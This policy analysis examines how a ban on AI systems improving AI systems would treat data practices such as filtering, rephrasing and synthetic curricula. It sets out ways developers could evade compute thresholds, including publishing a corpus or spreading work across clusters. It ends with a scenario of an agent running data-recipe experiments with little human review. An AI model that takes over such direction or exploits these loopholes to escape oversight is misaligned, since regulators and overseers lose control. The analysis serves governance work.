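The table shows how each proposal would apply to the practices as developers carry them out today, with people writing the instructions and choosing the data mixture. The entries for MIRI's draft are for training runs below 10²⁴ FLOP, because the draft bans all larger runs regardless of how the developer prepared the data.

| Proposal | Model-taught filter | Rephrasing | Text written from scratch | Hazard filter |
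|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Narrow Path* | Unclear | Unclear | Barred if it has a large effect | Unclear |
| ControlAI's later brief | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Beijing statement | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| MIRI's draft, known recipe | Allowed; above 10²² FLOP only if whitelisted | The same | The same | The same |
| MIRI's draft and related treaty, research on a better recipe | Barred or monitored | Barred or monitored | Barred or monitored | Probably allowed |
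| *Keep the Future Human* | Allowed up to the cap, with the annotator's training counted | Allowed up to the cap, with the rewriter's training counted | Allowed up to the cap, with the writer's training counted | Allowed up to the cap, with the annotator's training counted |
| *We Must Pace the Frontier* | Allowed within the agreed pace | Allowed within the agreed pace | Allowed within the agreed pace | Allowed within the agreed pace |

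## What a ban would have to exempt

A ban on AI systems that improve AI systems would have to permit at least four kinds of data preparation: training on crawls that contain unlabelled AI text, filtering with small classifiers, removing hazardous material, and reusing corpora that are already public. Inspectors could not reliably detect some of these practices, and stopping others would do more harm than good. Deciding what else to permit is harder.

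### Practices that are hard to bar

About a quarter of newly crawled web pages contain AI text, usually without a label, so anyone who trains on a recent crawl trains on some of it. A developer could comply with a strict ban by using only web crawls from before chatbots, but the resulting model would learn nothing about later events from its pretraining. The European Commission ran into this problem when it wrote rules for counting a model's training compute. An annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), *Training compute of general-purpose AI models*, lets developers leave out the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, on the grounds that such data "may be indistinguishable from other publicly accessible data".

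Small classifiers are hard to ban because they are ordinary software. The FineWeb pipeline uses one just to recognise English. A ban on every learned filter would return developers to the methods they used before GPT-3. A narrower ban might cover only classifiers trained on a language model's grades, but a finished classifier is a list of numbers, and an inspector could not tell from them whether Llama 3 or a group of students graded the pages. A company could also pay people to grade the sample pages and end up with a similar corpus.

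A ban would have to exempt hazard filters because, without them, new models would know more about building weapons, which is the opposite of what the ban's supporters want.

Many developers already have copies of published corpora. *EngGPT2* (Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that the Italian company Engineering Group trained on 2.5 trillion tokens. The shares listed in the paper imply that about 45 percent of the pretraining text came from FineWeb-Edu and another 14 percent from Nvidia's collection of largely synthetic exercises. The company relied on the datasets' creators for most of the cleaning and filtering. It calls the model "sovereign", but Llama 3's grades helped select much of the text, and models from Alibaba and DeepSeek wrote some of the rest. Engineering Group didn't have to run any of those models to get this text.

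No regulator could recall such corpora. The Hugging Face page for Nemotron-CC-v2, an enlarged version of Nvidia's rewritten crawl, recorded nearly 27,000 downloads in one month. Scher and colleagues, who drafted the MIRI treaty, think it is also infeasible to stop people from using models that anyone has been able to download, so they limit only further training of those models, to 10²³ FLOP. A ban could likewise permit corpora published before a certain date and require developers to register newer ones. If the regulator recorded a digital fingerprint of each old corpus on that date, a developer could not pass off a new one as old.

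### Six places to draw the line

The table shows how six possible rules would apply to the documented cases. The entries for the generator's capability assume that the regulator sets the threshold below the capability of the newest models.

| Rule | Permits | Prohibits |
|---|---|---|
| Role: models may select text but not write it | Llama 3, FineWeb-Edu, DCLM-Baseline, *Deep Ignorance* | Nemotron-CC, Kimi K2, Trinity Large, Phi, GPT-5's curriculum |
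| Grounding: models may also restate human documents, but not compose freely | The filters above, Nemotron-CC, Kimi K2's rewrites, most of Trinity Large's synthetic text | phi-1's textbooks, many of phi-4's exercises, probably GPT-5's curriculum |
| Human decision: people must choose the prompts and the mixture | Every case whose developer describes these steps | None of those cases |
| Generator's capability: only approved models, or those below a set level, may prepare data | Nemotron-CC and other rephrasing with small models | Synthetic data that GPT-5.6 generated for GPT-6 Astra |
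| Purpose: models may prepare data only to make a new model safer | *Deep Ignorance* | All the others |
| Compute: preparing the data counts towards a limit on training | Anything within the limit | The largest models, and smaller ones with expensive data |

### Selecting, restating and composing

The role rule would be the easiest to enforce. An inspector could sample documents at random from the corpus and look for each one in the raw crawl. Filters delete text but don't add any, so every sentence should appear there. A rephrased version of the railway engineer's page would fail this check.

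A company could get around the rule by having a subsidiary publish a billion model-written pages, crawling them along with the rest of the web, and keeping the ones its filter preferred. Every page would pass the inspector's check. The rule also doesn't depend on how much a practice improves a model. It would permit FineWeb-Edu's filter but prohibit Nemotron-CC's rewriting of good pages, even though the rewriting brought a much smaller gain.

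The grounding rule would permit rephrasing because the facts come from a human document. But a seed document may contribute almost nothing to the result. To build the collection that Engineering Group used, Nvidia had Qwen and DeepSeek models expand mathematics and science problems over several rounds into harder and more varied questions with solutions. phi-4's generators started from a passage and ended with exercises that required knowledge the passage did not contain. If any seed satisfied the rule, a developer could make freely composed text comply by giving the model a web page to start from.

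The rule would have to require that the source support the output, and developers would have to record which page led to which text. An inspector could then check a sample of pairs. If 1,000 random pairs contained no violations, the inspector could be 95 percent confident that fewer than 0.3 percent of all pairs violated the rule. At ten minutes a pair, this would take about 170 hours, which is little work for a corpus of a trillion tokens.

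Some pairs would be hard to judge. If a generated question is about a rail twice as long as the one on the engineer's page, the answer follows from the page but is not stated there. Prohibiting such steps would exclude many useful quiz questions, but permitting them would also allow long chains of reasoning in which the generator supplies most of the content.

### The person in charge and the model that writes

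A rule that people must choose the prompts and the mixture would change nothing in the pipelines documented so far. It would matter only if developers started letting a model make these choices. Even then, they could follow the wording of the rule without its intent, for example by having a model propose 500 prompts and a manager approve the one with the best test score.

To check whether a person really chose a prompt, an inspector could read the version history, the record software teams keep of each change and who made it, and then interview the people named there. Someone who really chose a prompt can usually explain which alternatives they rejected and why. This takes time and depends on honest records, but it doesn't require reading a trillion tokens of pretraining data.

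Limiting the generator's capability comes closest to addressing the fear of a loop that gets stronger, because that loop depends on each better model producing better data for the next. Developers who use models to rephrase text would lose little, since small models are good enough for that. But OpenAI would have needed a regulator's approval before using GPT-5.6 to generate data for GPT-6 Astra.

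Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit AI training by capability, but they limit computation because nobody can confidently predict before training what a model will be able to do. This problem does not arise with a generator, since evaluators can test it before the developer uses it. A lawyer's post on the forum LessWrong, *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* (2025), argues for measurable thresholds of this kind. The lawyer points out that nuclear agreements specify measurable limits, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or a missile that carries 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres, rather than banning "extinction-risk weapons".

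A developer could partly make up for a weak generator with more attempts. If an approved model solves a hard problem only once in 50 tries, software can run it 200 times and keep the answers that pass a check. The developer could also use a stronger, unapproved model to write the prompts, or fine-tune the approved model on text the stronger one wrote. An inspector could detect the fine-tuning by comparing the generator's parameters with those of the approved version. The inspector could then confirm that this model wrote the corpus by rerunning it on a sample of the recorded prompts with the same random settings. The outputs should be nearly identical, though small numerical differences between chips can change a few of them.

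### Safety as a purpose

An exemption for safety would permit hazard filters, but companies could also describe many quality filters as safety measures. Pages full of insults or conspiracy theories, for example, are often badly written, so a filter that removes bad writing would remove many of them too.

An inspector cannot examine why a developer filtered its data, but can measure the filter's effect by training one small model on the filtered data and another on the unfiltered data. A regulator could permit any filter that leaves general ability roughly unchanged. The full filter in *Deep Ignorance*, which lowered the MMLU score by only one point, would probably pass, and FineWeb-Edu's, which raised it by four, would not. The test would have to allow for small changes, because the *Deep Ignorance* filter also slightly raised the average score on four general tests, which may be noise.

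This test would be stricter than it sounds, because a filter that removed weapons knowledge would fail if it also happened to improve the model, and the developer would have an incentive to make it slightly worse.

### Counting the computation behind the data

A limit on computation doesn't require anyone to judge a model's role or a company's motives. But if the limit covers only training, a developer can train a smaller model and use the computation saved to improve the data.

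Two laws already use such thresholds, though crossing one only brings extra duties. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide from the evaluation organisation METR, puts the European threshold for safety duties at 10²⁵ FLOP and that of California's SB 53 at 10²⁶. A ban could borrow these laws' rules for counting compute, and the European Commission's rules are fairly detailed.

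To check whether a model reaches 10²⁵ FLOP, its developer has to add up all the computation that contributed to its capabilities. This includes the computation used to generate synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, even for samples that are discarded. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer trains on the best 10, the computation for all 100 counts.

The Commission does not count the computation used to generate public synthetic data or to run failed experiments whose results the developer discards. It also excludes the training of "parent" models used in distillation and of auxiliary models such as reward models. The annex does not mention grading web pages, which would presumably count under the general rule but takes too little computation to matter.

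As an invented example, take a developer who trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, that takes 6 × 100 billion × 15 trillion, or 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 10 percent below the threshold. One trillion of the tokens are rewritten web pages, and the originals were about as long. If the largest Llama 3 model did the rewriting, it read a trillion tokens and wrote a trillion:

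2 × 405 billion × 2 trillion ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That puts the total at 1.06 × 10²⁵, just above the threshold. Other ways of producing the same amount of text give very different results:

| Rewriter and method | FLOP for rewriting | Total under the Commission's rules |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, private corpus | 3.2 × 10²² | 9.03 × 10²⁴ |
| 405 billion parameters, private corpus | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 1.06 × 10²⁵ |
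| 405 billion parameters, best of ten versions, private corpus | 8.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.79 × 10²⁵ |
| 405 billion parameters, best of ten versions, public corpus | 8.9 × 10²⁴ | 9.0 × 10²⁴ |

When the rewriter produces ten versions of each page, preparing the data takes almost as much computation as training the model. A law that counted only training would put all four cases at 9.0 × 10²⁴.

The last row shows the largest loophole. By publishing the corpus, the developer removes half of the real total from the count, because the annex exempts publicly accessible data even if the developer generated it. Publishing has drawbacks for the developer, since competitors can use the data and outsiders can examine it. But the annex does not define "publicly accessible". Hugging Face describes Nvidia's corpus as publicly accessible even though users must accept conditions before downloading it. A developer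 could set conditions that few competitors would accept and still claim the exemption.

Another weakness is that a developer's estimate only has to be accurate to within 30 percent, in the developer's own best judgement. If the company with the private corpus and a single rewrite of each page reported 9.0 × 10²⁴, the true total would be 18 percent higher, which is within the margin. Developers must document their assumptions, so leaving out the rewriting on purpose would be risky, but a careless estimate could easily omit it too.

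The Commission's total also excludes the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Meta used to train the rewriter, which Anthony Aguirre's proposal would include. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) recommend a simpler correction, in which regulators assume a saving of up to about tenfold when a developer uses an existing model to train a new one, through distillation or similar methods. A tenfold adjustment would raise the example from 9.0 × 10²⁴ to 9.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Regulators wouldn't need to trace any ancestors, but a model with 1 percent synthetic text might get the same multiplier as phi-4. Pistillo and Villalobos admit that their estimates come from experiments not designed to measure such savings.

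They also say that using 100 to 1,000 times more computation than usual to run a finished model can usually replace about 99 percent of the computation for training it. They are concerned with models in use, where every answer requires the extra computation. A developer generating training data needs it only once, for example to have a model work at length on hard problems, and then trains the next model on the solutions. Nobody has shown that the same ratio holds for data, but even a much worse one would make generating data attractive if the computation for it weren't counted.

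An inspector can check a compute total with the Commission's hardware formula, which multiplies the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reached. At half of peak speed, the single rewrite by the 405-billion-parameter model would occupy about 1,250 H100 chips for a month. That would be hard to hide in one data centre, but each page is a separate job, so a developer could spread the work over hundreds of small rented clusters in different countries. A training run is much harder to split up this way. Inspectors would then have to rely on invoices and cloud companies' records to find the rewriting.

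Engineering Group's compute count is an example of how the rules work in practice. Ciarfaglia and colleagues report 5.7 × 10²² FLOP, the sum of the company's own training phases. They leave out the compute used to generate Nvidia's synthetic exercises, and they don't have to include it if those exercises count as public data. About 360 billion tokens of the pretraining text came from that collection. One of the Qwen3 models Nvidia used has 22 billion active parameters. If a model of that size wrote all of the text, generating it took about 1.6 × 10²² FLOP, more than a quarter of the official total. Engineering Group's model is so far below the threshold that the omission makes no difference.

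### Licences and detection

Most of these checks require records of where the text came from. Companies already keep some, because model owners attach conditions to the use of their models' output. Nvidia's *Nemotron-Pre-Training-Dataset-v1 Release* (2025) lists 17 models used to create the data, from DeepSeek, Mistral, Alibaba and Nvidia itself. Nvidia warns that a model trained on the data and then distributed "may be subject to" the terms of the Qwen and DeepSeek licences.

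Nvidia reports that Mistral NeMo generated 1,629 billion tokens of Nemotron-CC-v2 and Qwen3-30B-A3B generated 879 billion. The European disclosure form has no field for such counts. A regulator could require every developer to keep them and pass them on with the data.

However, the list has a gap, because licence records show which model wrote a text but not which model selected it. Nvidia puts the remaining 3,360 billion tokens under "Without using LLM" (large language model), yet this corpus is based on Nemotron-CC, whose pages Nvidia sorted with classifiers trained on grades from two models.

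The information can also get lost at the next step. In their table of datasets, Ciarfaglia and colleagues list Nvidia's agreement as the licence for the synthetic exercises and don't mention Qwen or DeepSeek. Someone who trained a model on EngGPT2's output would have to check Nvidia's page to learn that Qwen's or DeepSeek's terms might apply.

Nvidia's data agreement (2025) would make outside checks harder. It permits only internal training and forbids users from sharing the datasets. Users also need Nvidia's consent to publish test results about the data, though not about the models they train on it. A researcher who found free compositions among the supposed rewrites could not simply publish the samples. Official inspectors would need legal powers to override these terms.

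Where records are missing, inspectors would have to detect AI text from the writing itself. The better of the two detectors that Visokay and colleagues used on Common Crawl caught only an estimated 36 percent of AI text in languages other than English. Rephrased pages are probably harder to detect than average, since their facts and some of their wording come from people.

A weak detector can still reveal that a large share of a corpus is synthetic. Suppose it catches 36 percent of AI documents and wrongly flags 3 percent of human ones. In an ordinary crawl where 24 percent of the documents contain AI text, it flags about 11 percent of all documents. If the developer replaces 40 percent of that crawl with rewritten pages, it flags about 21 percent, and an inspector would notice the difference. If the developer replaces only 5 percent, it flags about 12 percent, but any quality filter might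 cause the same small rise.

Readers are not dependable detectors either. Commenters on the lawyer's LessWrong post could not agree on whether it counted as a model's writing or a person's, even though the author was there to answer questions. A moderator thought much of it was verbatim model prose. The lawyer replied that the ideas were original and that a model had only trimmed and edited the text and written the summary at the top. One reader who had skimmed the post noticed nothing suspicious. Another listed telltale signs, such as frequent bold type, and a third objected that most of them were features of their own writing. The moderator also admitted to missing a model's part in a different post.

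### Do the exemptions swallow the rule?

Critics of exemptions expect companies to use them to do what the ban was supposed to prevent. The lawyer compares this to multinationals that avoid tax by staying just inside the law, and guesses that they still manage to do about 80 percent of what the law was meant to stop. If the only penalty is a fine, companies can treat it as a business expense. According to Kodama and Chen, the maximum fine under SB 53 is a million dollars per violation, which is little compared with the cost of training a leading model.

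Exemptions for data preparation would be easy to exploit. Suppose a company wants its strongest model to write a curriculum for the next one, as o3 did for GPT-5. If any one exemption is enough, the company could qualify in four ways. It could attach a web page to every exercise and call the result rewriting, or have a manager sign off on the prompts. It could also claim a safety purpose because the prompts mention avoiding harmful content, or publish the corpus behind a registration form so that the computation doesn't count.

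An exemption that required developers to meet several conditions at once would allow much less. It could require that people choose the prompts and the mixture, that a human source support each generated text, and that all generation count towards a limit on computation. FineWeb-Edu and the *Deep Ignorance* filter would qualify, and most of Nemotron-CC probably would too. phi-4 would not qualify, and the tiny phi-1 would qualify only if the rule also had a minimum size like the one in MIRI's draft.

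Even this version prohibits phi-4 while permitting much more capable models that learned mostly from web pages. That supports the opposing view, that a ban should not be about data because the danger lies in AI systems that improve AI without people and faster than people can follow. ControlAI's later brief and the Beijing statement are both closer to this view. Data preparation under human direction is neither autonomous nor especially fast, since months pass between one generation of models and the next. A ban aimed at autonomy and speed would therefore not cover these practices, and would need few exemptions.

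For the pipelines that developers have described so far, this is the better argument. Its weakness is that an agent (a model that carries out long tasks with software tools) could take over the direction without visibly changing the data. It could read a sample of web pages, write a new rephrasing prompt, have a small model rewrite a few billion tokens, train a test model on them, compare the scores and try again. A training run of the size DatologyAI used for most of its experiments takes around two hours on 16 H100 chips. At that rate, the agent could try about 360 recipes a month, not counting the time for rewriting.

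Parts of this process already run without people. phi-4's generators criticised and revised their own exercises, and Yu and Xiong trained a rewriter on rewards that another model assigned. Evidence from 2026 suggests that models may also be able to make the larger decisions, such as which prompt or mixture to test next. In Anthropic's comparison of similar research decisions, Mythos Preview did better than human researchers more often than not. But this doesn't show that an agent designed the training data of any released model, and none of the technical reports on phi-4, Nemotron 3 Nano or Trinity Large describes an agent in charge of the pretraining data.

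If a developer did put one in charge, the ban's effect would depend on what people had to approve. Suppose the agent runs its 360 experiments and gives a researcher a ranked list, and the researcher picks the recipe at the top. A ban that required a person to approve every change to the recipe would prevent this. If a person only had to approve the final recipe, the process would be allowed, and the company would do in a month what might take a team of people a year. The word "autonomous" doesn't make clear which rule applies, so the law would have to state how many changes a system may make before a person reviews them.
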